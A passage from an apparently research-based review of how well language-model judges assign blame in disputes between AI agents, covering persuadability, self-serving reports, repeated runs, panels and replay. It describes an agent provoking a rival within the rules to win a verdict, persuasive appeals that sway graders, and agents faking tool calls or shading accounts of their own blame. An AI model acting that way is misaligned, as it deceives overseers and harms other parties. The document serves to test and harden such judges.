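A can win a favourable verdict through its conduct even if the judge has no flaw. Suppose the judge is instructed to blame whoever first broke a rule. The cluster's rules allow A to cancel B's bookings as often as it likes, but they forbid B from locking A out. If B eventually does so, B is the first to break a rule. A judge that reads the log perfectly will therefore blame B, and improving a judge's accuracy makes that verdict more likely.

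A can also keep trying, because under this rule none of its attempts counts against it. If each cancellation has a 20% chance of making B break a rule, the chance that B has broken one is about 67% after five cancellations (1 − 0.8⁵) and about 89% after ten.

A rule that gives weight to provocation would make repeated attempts riskier for A, since the judge could count the whole series of cancellations against A if A didn't need the slots. A provocateur also benefits if the judge tends to miss politely worded hostility, as many models do.

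No published experiment appears to have measured how often an agent could win a verdict through its conduct alone. Researchers have done much more work on how statements influence judges, but most of the judges in those experiments graded work or decided questions of law or fact rather than assigning blame for a conflict.

### Persuasive language in wrong answers

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested whether persuasive language could raise the scores of wrong mathematics answers. They took up to 100 questions from each of six collections and had GPT-4o write a solution to each with a deliberate error, and people checked the solutions. Fourteen models then scored them from 0 to 5, with and without a short appeal to the grader. The seven kinds of appeal included flattery, pity and claims about what most people think. None of them affects whether a solution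 is correct, so a fair grader should not raise its score.

Hwang and colleagues call GPT-4o the most robust of these judges, but also report that the smaller GPT-4o mini was less susceptible. GPT-4o's average score on a collection rose by at most 4.2%, from 3.16 to 3.30. The largest rise among the four judges with detailed results was 8.0%, for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The appeals often backfired with GPT-4o. Across the 42 combinations of seven appeals and six collections, the average score GPT-4o gave rose in 14 and fell in 28, by as much as 6.5%. The average score from Qwen 2.5 14B rose in 40. GPT-4o may have marked the answers down because it detected manipulation, but the experiment didn't test this. Chance could also explain some of the pattern, because all seven comparisons on a collection use the same original score. If that score happened to be high, all seven appeals would seem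 to backfire.

A change of 0.14 points on a five-point scale would seldom matter to a student, but it could matter more in a dispute, where the judge chooses between two parties and the choice may be close. Hwang and colleagues also tested this kind of choice. They had Qwen 2.5 14B compare two solutions to each of 100 problems, in both orders. One set of solutions won 36% of the comparisons when neither set contained an appeal. Adding appeals to that set raised its share to at most 42%, and appeals to pity lowered it slightly. This is a small change for 100 problems, and most of the gain came from comparisons that had been ties. In a dispute, the equivalent would be a judge that would have blamed both parties equally but instead favoured the one that pleaded its case.

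Telling Qwen to ignore attempts at persuasion and mark only the solution weakened some appeals but not others. Asking the model to reason before scoring tended to make the problem worse, because it often included the persuasive language in its justification.

### Newer models and skilled advocates

The newest judge in that experiment was GPT-4.1 mini, from April 2025. Suttle and Lillis tested more recent models on their 15 split appeals, in 20 set-ups that included GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Four models served as advocates, and in each trial a judge read arguments from two of them, which the researchers had assigned to the sides at random. If the quality of the advocate made no difference, each would win about half of its trials. The researchers therefore measured a judge's persuadability as

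p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of trials each advocate won against the other, and n is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100, p is (75 − 25) / 200 = 0.25, its distance from an even split.

All 20 set-ups were persuadable to some extent. On average, the stronger advocate in a pair won between 58% and 71% of trials, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90%. The large closed models were among the less easily swayed judges. With them, the strongest advocate beat the weakest in about 66% to 79% of trials.

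Some of this influence is desirable, because a judge should respond to a better argument. Suttle and Lillis repeated the experiment after giving every advocate a summary of the arguments from the real case, to learn how much depended on the points an advocate thought of. For most judges, the gap between advocates hardly narrowed, which suggests that presentation mattered as well as content. If the same is true of disputes between agents, an owner could improve its chances by having a more capable model write its account of the same log.

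Low persuadability isn't always a good sign either. The 63% came from GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning. Suttle and Lillis point out that a judge can appear independent because it cannot tell strong arguments from weak ones and decides by position or at random.

Manipulative arguments can sway people too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read a debate between two models about which suspect was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used rhetoric designed to exploit a bias in human judgment. This rhetoric shifted people's verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether the side was accusing the real culprit or an innocent suspect. But the researchers had kept only manipulated debates that changed at least one model's verdict, so manipulative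 rhetoric in general may have a smaller effect.

### Accusations in agents' reports

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that judges can also give more weight to an agent's own account than to its recorded actions, and that warnings reduce this problem but don't eliminate it.

An experiment in *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) is closer to a dispute between owners, because its agents worked for up to six companies and the question was where a fault had started. In a simulated supply chain, six agents handled an order in turn, and each filed a report. Arslan planted an error at one of the first five steps, and a separate model, the auditor, had to name that step. An agent that noticed a problem could guess its origin in its report, and these guesses were often wrong.

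The table shows how often the auditor, a mid-sized Qwen model, named the right step when the agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini.

| What the auditor read | No agent had named the right step | At least one agent had |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' reports | 4.1% | 70.5% |
| The same reports without the agents' guesses | 45.2% | 55.7% |
| The original documents | 60.3% | 76.7% |

A random guess among the five steps would be right 20% of the time, so an accuracy of 4.1% means the auditor was adopting the agents' mistakes. In 95% of runs, it named a step that an agent had suggested. More capable auditors had the same weakness. When every suggestion was wrong, GPT-5 was right in 5% of runs with GPT-4.1 mini agents and 16% with Claude Haiku 4.5 agents. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 13.5% and 46%, respectively. Removing the suggestions improved all four figures, but it also discards useful information when the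 suggestions are good.

The agents in this experiment were cooperating and had no reason to mislead anyone, but a provocateur would have one. If A and B accuse each other and one of them is to blame, at least one accusation names the right party, and an auditor that only repeats accusations would have to choose between them. The danger is greater when only one party complains. If A writes several complaints about B, and B writes only what it needs to get its bookings back, every accusation in the log names B.

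Hearing an opposing argument seems to help the judge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 7B judged claims about Covid and the climate. Both lost accuracy when a single adviser argued for the wrong answer. They were harder to mislead when a second model argued the other side, and the weaker judge benefited more.

Arslan also found evidence that auditors don't accept everything they read. In some runs, an agent reported an error when there was none. The auditor, now told that there might be no error, named nobody in about 66% of these false alarms from GPT-4.1 mini agents and 37% of those from Claude Haiku agents. It also made no accusations in 7,996 error-free runs in which every agent stayed silent. A party's statements about itself can even count against it, as they did for Reddit narrators who insisted they had done nothing wrong.

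### Are agents' accounts of their own blame informative?

A judge can't ignore what an agent writes about itself, because often only that agent can give its excuse. Whether the agent's account helps the judge depends on how accurately it describes what the agent did.

A model may explain the same failure differently when it was the one that failed. In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 logs of failures between two agents, written so that the cause could be either the agent's own mistake or something outside it, such as vague instructions. Each model judged every log twice, once as the agent and once as an outside observer. In 23 logs, GPT-5.1 blamed outside causes when it was the agent and blamed the agent when it was the observer. It did the reverse in only 3, so random variation is unlikely to explain the difference.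 When the failures were between a human and an agent, the numbers were 5 and 1.

Arslan tested a similar idea, that agents protect their own company, and rejected it. With six companies in the chain, GPT-4.1 mini agents traced an error correctly 6.1% of the time when it had started in their own company and 37.2% of the time when it had started in another. Position in the chain explains this gap, because an agent at the step where the error entered saw it arrive with the incoming material and so blamed an earlier step. The same pattern appeared when one company owned all six agents, and company boundaries explained none of the gap once Arslan compared agents in the same position.

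These results are compatible, because Li, Wu and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous failures. Who provoked whom is often ambiguous too, so a self-serving account seems a greater risk in a quarrel than in a supply chain.

Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, compared how people and agents share blame after a joint loss. Pairs played a game in which each player chose a place to search for food, numbered from 1 to 9. Higher numbers offered more food but a greater risk of attack by a predator. The pair went to the midpoint of their choices and shared the gain or loss. Each player then rated its own share of the credit or blame on a five-level scale from 0 (all the partner's) to 1 (all its own). The players were 764 people from an earlier study and 800 agents, which all ran on Llama 3.3 70B but had different attitudes to risk written into their prompts.

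People claimed more credit for gains than they accepted blame for losses, by an average of 0.081. The gap for agents was 0.031, so they were less self-serving by this measure.

The agents' ratings of their own blame distinguished riskier choices from safer ones less than people's ratings did. A player that chose a riskier place than its partner contributed more to the danger and should bear more of the blame. Among people, the riskier partner accepted 0.619 of the blame on average and the safer one 0.300, a difference of 0.319. Among agents, the figures were 0.568 and 0.430, a difference of 0.138. The agents chose the exact midpoint of the scale in 74% of ratings, so if A and B each accepted half the blame for the lockout, a judge would learn very little about what either had done.

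The agents' ratings were also barely related to how far they compromised with their partners, and Okada and colleagues warn against relying on such self-reports for oversight. But they tested only one model, and its agents were partners who lost nothing by accepting blame. An agent whose owner might have to pay for the damage could answer differently.

### What a party can and cannot shape

How much of the record A can influence depends on who keeps it. The table covers the case where the cluster's operator records every action and its time, and A can't edit this record.

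| Part of the record | What A can do |
|---|---|
| A's messages, stated reasons and accusations | Write whatever it likes |
| A's actions | Choose them beforehand, but not change them afterwards |
| B's actions | Affect them only indirectly, by provoking or deceiving B |
| The order and times of events | Choose when to act, but not alter the recorded times |
| Whether A ran a job in the slot it took | Decide whether to run one, but not change the record of it |

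If the judge receives A's own transcript instead, A may control much more. It could fake tool calls, as some agents in the Hugging Face attack did, and its owner could leave out the first cancellation.

A judge can check many of A's statements against the operator's record, but not A's intentions. The record also does not protect against provocation within the rules, because even a complete and accurate one would still show A making permitted cancellations and B carrying out a forbidden lockout.

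## How should a judge be tested and used?

No published study appears to have tested a complete procedure for judging disputes between agents. Experiments with other kinds of judges support most of the following steps, which the person running the judge would take in this order:

1. State the rule of blame.
2. Give the parties neutral labels.
3. Separate recorded acts from the parties' statements.
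4. Have the judge list the acts and their likely effects before its verdict.
5. Run the judge several times.
6. Allow it to answer "cannot tell".
7. Send unstable cases to a person.

### Stating the rule of blame

The verdict on the cluster log depends on the rule used to assign blame. The agents' owners should agree on a rule before any dispute, because afterwards each will know which rule favours its own agent. The rule needs only a few sentences, but the owners may take a long time to agree on it.

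A clearer rule can make judges agree more with one another without making them agree more with people. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports this for five judges, after Claude Opus 5.5 had clarified their instructions without seeing any human labels. By contrast, a judge of failed airline runs became much more accurate when its prompt explained the labelling convention. The results probably differed because the convention came from the researchers who made the labels, while Claude's clarifications were guesses at what the human raters wanted. A model can therefore help to word a rule of blame, but the owners have to decide what the rule should count.

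Judges don't always follow the rule they are given. *TenetBench* (2026), a study of professional codes of ethics, cites work by Weng, Feng and Xie in which moving a policy's exceptions into a section at the top, without changing its content, flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond normal variation. A judge may also keep the same verdict when the rule itself changes, and the provocation test can reveal this.

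Adding detail to a judge's prompt may not help. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) advises against overly complex prompts unless evidence from the same field shows that they improve performance.

### Neutral labels and separate records

Calling one speaker "Me" lowered the blame that models assigned to that speaker, so logs given to the judge should use labels such as "Agent 1" and "Agent 2". A program can easily substitute these labels and swap them in half of the runs, which also provides the data for a swap test. It must also replace names in file paths and messages. The labels won't disguise an agent's writing style, and adding them should not remove relevant facts. If one agent belongs to the cluster's administrator, for example, the log should still state what that agent is allowed to do.

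The next step is to label each entry as recorded by the operator or written by one of the parties. It is better to label the parties' statements than to remove them, because removal could discard useful information, as it did for Arslan's auditors. "Urgent job" shows only that A wrote those words, but a threat is also an act, so it belongs in the list of acts.

Judges may then trust the official record too much. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), judges checked whether documents were up to date. When the record they received had gaps, they missed faults they had caught from the texts alone. After a warning about the gaps, or when the record was given less authority, Gemini and GPT-5.5 again caught most or all of these faults, and Claude caught seven of eight. But false alarms also returned to about their level without a record. The judges seemed to switch from trusting the record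 to trusting the texts, without weighing the two item by item. The test used only 24 pairs, so it could have missed small effects.

This step takes more work than relabelling because the operator must keep a record that the parties can't edit, and someone has to write software that sorts the entries.

### Listing the acts before the verdict

The judge should be asked what each act made more likely, because asking generally whether an explanation is correct can miss this. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) had three models rate explanations of why a request had failed. An explanation was valid if changing exactly the facts it named would have made the request succeed. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the models rated 84–89% of explanations highly, and ranked a valid explanation above an invalid one in only 56–62% of pairs. When asked directly whether changing those facts would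 work, GPT-6 Luna ranked 97% of pairs correctly, Gemma 92% and Qwen 67%.

For the cluster log, the direct question is "Would B have locked A out if A had left the second booking alone?" This question is harder than the ones in that study because no written rule determines how B behaves.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested a way to stop a judge from fitting its evidence to its verdict. The judges compared two summaries of a document. In the strictest version, the judge first wrote notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and quoted the passages supporting each note. It then scored the summaries using only these notes, which it could no longer change.

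In most of the tests, the two summaries were paraphrases of each other, and labels attributed one to a language model and the other to an older kind of program. The judge gave a verdict with the labels swapped, then learned the correct labels. Depending on the model, judges that had given a verdict directly changed it in 76% to 85% of cases, while judges with locked notes changed it in 5% to 22%.

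Naming the four criteria without locking any notes hardly helped, since judges still changed 76% to 82% of their verdicts. It also made them more susceptible to padding. Redundant text shifted verdicts towards the padded summary by 9 to 14 percentage points when the prompt only named the criteria, compared with 4 to 11 points for direct verdicts and 0 to 2 with locked notes. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and their five models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the benefit for stronger models is unknown.

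For a conflict log, the judge's notes would quote each relevant entry and state its likely effect, such as "A cancels the booking after B asked for the last one back, which makes a hostile reply more likely." The judge would then apply the rule of blame to these notes. This takes two or three model calls instead of one. It can also miss provocation, because an act that the judge leaves out of its notes can't affect the verdict, so the tester should check the notes as well as the verdict.

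### Why stated reasons don't prove how a judge decided

A language model produces its explanation the same way it produces any other text, so the explanation may not mention what changed the verdict, even if the model writes its reasoning first.

Tapwal and colleagues looked for this problem by comparing explanations written with and without misleading labels. They kept only the cases where the label did not change the verdict. The wording of the explanation still fitted the label in about 43% of these cases for Mistral, 25% to 35% for Llama, and at most about 10% for the other three models. A badge that carried no information had a similar effect on Mistral and Llama.

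The explanations also changed a great deal on average, but the reported size of the change is hard to believe. The average distance was between 0.75 and 0.81, where the paper's formula makes 0.5 unrelated and 1 opposite. Two explanations of the same verdict on the same texts should be much closer than that. The figures on label wording are easier to interpret, though they also depend on an automatic comparison of meanings.

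A judge's explanation can also omit something that affected its verdict. *The Silent Judge* (Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani) reports that judges of long answers and creative writing relied on shortcuts in the prompt without acknowledging them.

Suppose a judge blames B "because the rules forbid lockouts". The tester can change the instructions to say that the rules permit lockouts, then run the judge on the same log several more times. If the judge still blames B in nearly every run, the rule was not necessary for its verdict. If the verdict changes, the rule mattered, but other things the judge didn't mention may have mattered too.

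A judge's explanation is still useful because a reader can check whether the log entries it quotes exist and support the verdict. This tests the judge's argument, but to learn what influenced the judge, the tester has to change the input and see whether the verdict changes.

### Running the judge several times

A judge can give different verdicts on the same input even at temperature zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and at zero the model should always choose the most probable one. *TenetBench* explains that providers process requests in batches, and a change in the batch can slightly alter the arithmetic. Weng and colleagues found that three identical runs disagreed on 0.7% to 6.8% of verdict pairs.

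*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that, at temperature zero, variation in verdicts ranged from 0.13% for a Claude Haiku model to between 5% and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On close calls it was about 40%. Higher temperatures make verdicts less repeatable. Norman and colleagues cite studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature zero, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) describes a safety-testing tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute that never set the temperature, so the provider's default of 1.0 applied, and borderline cases switched between pass and fail.

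The evidence closest to conflict logs comes from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 runs in which an agent had not covered all its files, deciding whether the agent admitted this, left it out or claimed otherwise. It judged each run eight times and reached the same verdict every time on 705 of them (91.1%). A single verdict matched the run's majority verdict 97.7% of the time.

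Answers to narrower questions were even more consistent. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 checked 510 small, self-contained points five times each and reached the same verdict every time on 99.2% of them. "Did A cancel a booking at step 3?" is this kind of question, but "Who escalated?" is probably more like the close calls.

The right number of runs depends on how evenly the verdicts split. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it took an average of 11 runs for the majority verdict to have a 95% chance of matching the majority verdict from 50 runs. It would be cheaper to run every log three times and add more runs only when the verdicts differ than to run every log 11 times.

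A steady verdict can still be wrong. If each run independently has a probability p of being right, the majority of three runs is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Majority voting makes a judge worse on the cases it usually gets wrong. If each vote is independent and has a 70% chance of being correct, the majority of three votes is correct 78.4% of the time. If each vote has a 30% chance, that falls to 21.6%. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, usually gave the wrong answer on 19.8% of the items it checked. On those items, its accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 4.4% with five.

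When a judge is run repeatedly, correct verdicts that become wrong can cancel out much of the gain from wrong verdicts that become correct. In *LifeSearch* (2026), taking the majority of three runs raised accuracy by at most 0.42 percentage points. In *PReMISE* (2026), about 60% of a judge's failures became correct under repeated sampling, but the check covered only failures, and some of the judge's correct verdicts might also have become wrong. The main reason to repeat a run is to find cases where the verdict is unstable.

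Each repeated run must also make a new call to the judge. *MagTrace* (2026) reports that a service had been returning saved replies, so three supposed votes were one answer repeated. New calls gave the same verdicts in that project, but the saved replies would have hidden any disagreement between runs.

### "Cannot tell" and cases for a person

Allowing judges to answer "cannot tell" may not be enough to make them use it. Tapwal and colleagues allowed all their judges to call a tie. When the two summaries had the same content and no labels, judges that gave a verdict directly almost never called one, while judges with locked notes called one in 82% to 94% of cases.

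A tie between summaries can mean that the judge has enough evidence to blame both parties equally, so the instructions should offer "both" as a separate answer from "cannot tell". The tester should then check that the judge uses "cannot tell" when it should, for example by comparing its answers on the cluster log with and without the operator's record of whether A used the slot it took. Without that record, the judge should be less willing to decide whether A meant to provoke B. Allowing "cannot tell" leaves some disputes undecided, and a judge could overuse it to avoid difficult cases.

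Cases that remain undecided or get different verdicts should go to a person. In the study of 774 agent runs, the verdicts on 69 were not unanimous. A person would need about an hour to read a log of 20,000 tokens, so 69 logs of that length would take about 69 hours. The reader should not see the judge's verdict before reaching their own, since it could influence them. *TenetBench* withheld it from its human annotator entirely.

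The person should also read a random sample of the stable cases. Otherwise nobody will discover the disputes in which the judge gives the same wrong answer every time.

### What the test results mean

Before relying on a judge, the tester needs logs for which people have agreed on how to assign blame without seeing the judge's answers. On these logs, the judge should pass the swap and provocation tests and assign blame more accurately than a program that only looks at who acted first or last.

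The number of logs limits how precise the result can be. Suppose the judge agrees with people on 80% of 200 logs. The 95% margin is approximately

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.055

or 5.5 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 74.5% to 85.5%. Halving the margin would take four times as many logs. Running the same 200 logs five times would not do it, because the verdicts on one log are not independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives a similar warning about counting ten judges' votes on 100 pairs as 1,000 separate observations.

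A judge can also have a good agreement rate even when many of its accusations are wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 logs contain a hidden provocateur. The judge detects the provocateur in 70 of those logs, but wrongly reports one in 90 of the other 900.

| | Judge makes an accusation | Judge makes none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden provocateur | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| No hidden provocateur | 90 | 810 | 900 |
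| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

Only 70 of the judge's 160 accusations (44%) are right. Its overall accuracy is 88%, which is lower than the 90% that a program would reach by never accusing anyone.

The share of accusations that are correct depends heavily on how common provocateurs are. If the tester had used 500 logs with a provocateur and 500 without, the same judge would have made 350 correct accusations and 50 wrong ones, so 87.5% would have been correct. Test sets often contain equal numbers of each kind of log because this makes testing more efficient. The share from such a set is a poor estimate of the share in ordinary logs, where provocateurs may be rare.

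### Panels of different models

Asking a second judge to confirm each accusation would help a great deal if the two judges made independent errors. With the same catch and false-alarm rates as the first, the second judge would confirm 49 of the 70 correct accusations and 9 of the 90 wrong ones, so about 84% of the confirmed accusations would be right. If the judges instead tended to make the same mistakes, and the second confirmed 60 of the correct accusations and 45 of the wrong ones, only 57% of the confirmed accusations would be right.

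The available evidence suggests that errors do overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on short questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority of 100 people as the correct answer. He estimated the number of independent votes in the panel as

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the answer is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above about 2.6.

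The panel did little or no better than its best member. It was right on 72.0% of the questions, compared with 71.8% for Qwen3-32B alone, and on 77.7% in a second collection, compared with 84.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed, so panels may have similar problems with arguments about provocation.

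Other studies found similar overlap in errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, and that differences in model family or prompt style did not remove the shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models made the same errors as a typed decision model more often than would be expected if their errors were independent.

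Panels can still be worthwhile. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they did better than any single configuration. Errors were more correlated within a model family (0.53) than across families (0.34), so a judge from another developer should add more than a second prompt for the same model. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) found that in a panel of GPT, Gemini and Claude models, the third member often cast the deciding vote.

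Three judges from different model families cost about three times as much as one. Disagreement among them is a good reason to send a case to a person, but unanimous agreement is weaker evidence than it seems that the verdict is right. The tester should also find out which judge is best alone, since it may do as well as all three together for less money.

### Analysts who examine the log first

Some systems combine several analyses of a log into one verdict. Banerjee, Nair and Borogovac (2025), in *Where Did It All Go Wrong?*, gave logs of failed runs from Who&When to three copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with different roles. The "conservative" role required strong evidence, for example, and the "skeptical" role involved questioning assumptions. Each copy analyzed the log separately, and the system then took a vote weighted by each copy's reported confidence.

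This method identified the right agent in 67% to 69% of the logs and the exact step in 27% to 29%. Reading the whole log once identified the right agent in 53% to 58%. On the longer logs, the analysts used about 54,000 tokens per log instead of 17,000, at a cost of about $0.15. Using six analysts raised the cost further without improving accuracy. Replacing the model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised agent accuracy from 68.4% to 78.8%, but that is a difference of only about six logs out of 58.

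In *Who Broke the System?*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a judge propose an answer, had several evaluators check it, and used the evaluators' comments to train the judge further. Going from one evaluator to three raised accuracy in identifying the agent at fault from 35.7% to 69.0%, but using five or seven brought no consistent further improvement. The test set was small, and every evaluator saw the judge's proposal, which could have influenced the evaluators' own answers.

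The person running the judge could assign one analyst to argue for each party in a dispute and have a final judge read both arguments, whereas the analysts in these two systems don't debate one another. Experiments on factual claims suggest that an opposing argument makes a judge harder to mislead. The same model should argue for both parties, since a more capable advocate tends to win. No one appears to have tested this arrangement on blame between agents.

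### Checking a verdict by counterfactual replay

If a judge claims that A's second cancellation led to the lockout, replay can test the claim. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, used a careful version to check links that a model had found between agents' messages. For each link, they replayed the receiving agent under three conditions, three times each:

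- with its original input
- with the supposed cause removed
- with the input rewritten but its content unchanged

The third condition, a sham edit, shows whether rewriting the text by itself changes the result. The output in question appeared in 95.8% of replays with the original input, 96.0% with the sham edit and 2.1% with the cause removed. Replay confirmed 149 of the 160 links.

For the cluster dispute, suppose B locks A out in 18 of 20 replays of the original log and 17 of 20 after a sham edit, but in only 5 of 20 without the second cancellation. Compared with the sham edit, the cancellation then raised the chance of a lockout from 25% to 85%, so the estimated δ in the blameworthiness formula is about 60 percentage points. The replays don't show whether A could have foreseen the effect or had a good reason for cancelling.

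Replay can miss a cause when another event would have had the same effect. If either of A's cancellations alone would have provoked B, removing only one changes almost nothing. The tester should therefore remove each separately and then both together.

Jiang and colleagues replayed one agent's response at a time. Xia and colleagues warn that replaying whole runs can give unstable results, because changing one step also changes later prompts, tool results and coordination. Replaying whole runs is also slow. On the Magentic-One logs, a replay-based method took 6,752 seconds and cost $3.204, while Xia and colleagues' method took 315 seconds and cost $0.148, including training.

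Testing every combination of agents takes many more model calls with each added agent. Jiang and colleagues needed seven times as many calls for three agents as for a single pass, because three agents form seven possible groups. Four agents form 15. A dispute between two agents over one or two acts takes far fewer calls to replay. Access is the harder requirement, because B's owner has to supply the same model and instructions, and may refuse if the result could hurt its case.

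### Matching the use to the cost of an error

A judge that is right in 44% of its accusations can still be useful for sorting logs. A person who reads the 160 logs it flagged will find 70 provocateurs, while reading 160 logs at random would turn up about 16. Each false alarm means reading one unnecessary log. One run of a cheap model may be enough for this, as long as someone occasionally checks the logs it didn't flag. For large-scale evaluation, Dev and colleagues found automated graders about as accurate as nonexperts and cheaper, and they recommend using them.

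Research statistics don't require every verdict to be right, but they do require the error rates to be known. The judge in the example reports a provocateur in 16% of logs when the true share is 10%. A researcher can correct this with

(share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

which gives (0.16 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.10. The correction fails if the error rates change. If the false-alarm rate is really 12% in the new logs, the judge will flag 17.8% of them, and the same formula will give 13%.

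Random variation between runs of the judge matters less for such statistics. In the study of 774 agent runs, changing which of the eight verdicts was used for each run moved the main rates by less than one percentage point. The choice of judge matters more. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, 12 of 15 comparisons between pairs of systems kept the same winner in every rerun of the main judge, but only 8 did so with every judge. A researcher should therefore repeat the analysis with a different judge model before reporting that one company's agents provoke more disputes than another's.

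Penalties on an agent or its owner need much stronger evidence, because 90 of the 160 accusations in the example would fall on agents that had provoked nobody. A person should make the decision after reading the original log, and both owners should be able to see the evidence and challenge it. Replay is worth the expense here if the owners allow it, though the expense is easier to justify for a ban or a large bill than for a warning.

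The evidence needed also depends on what the penalty is for. The operator needs only its own record and the cluster's rules to penalise B for the lockout, so it doesn't have to ask a language model who escalated. Penalising A for provoking B depends on what A could have foreseen and whether A needed the slot, and a judge can't establish either from the log alone.
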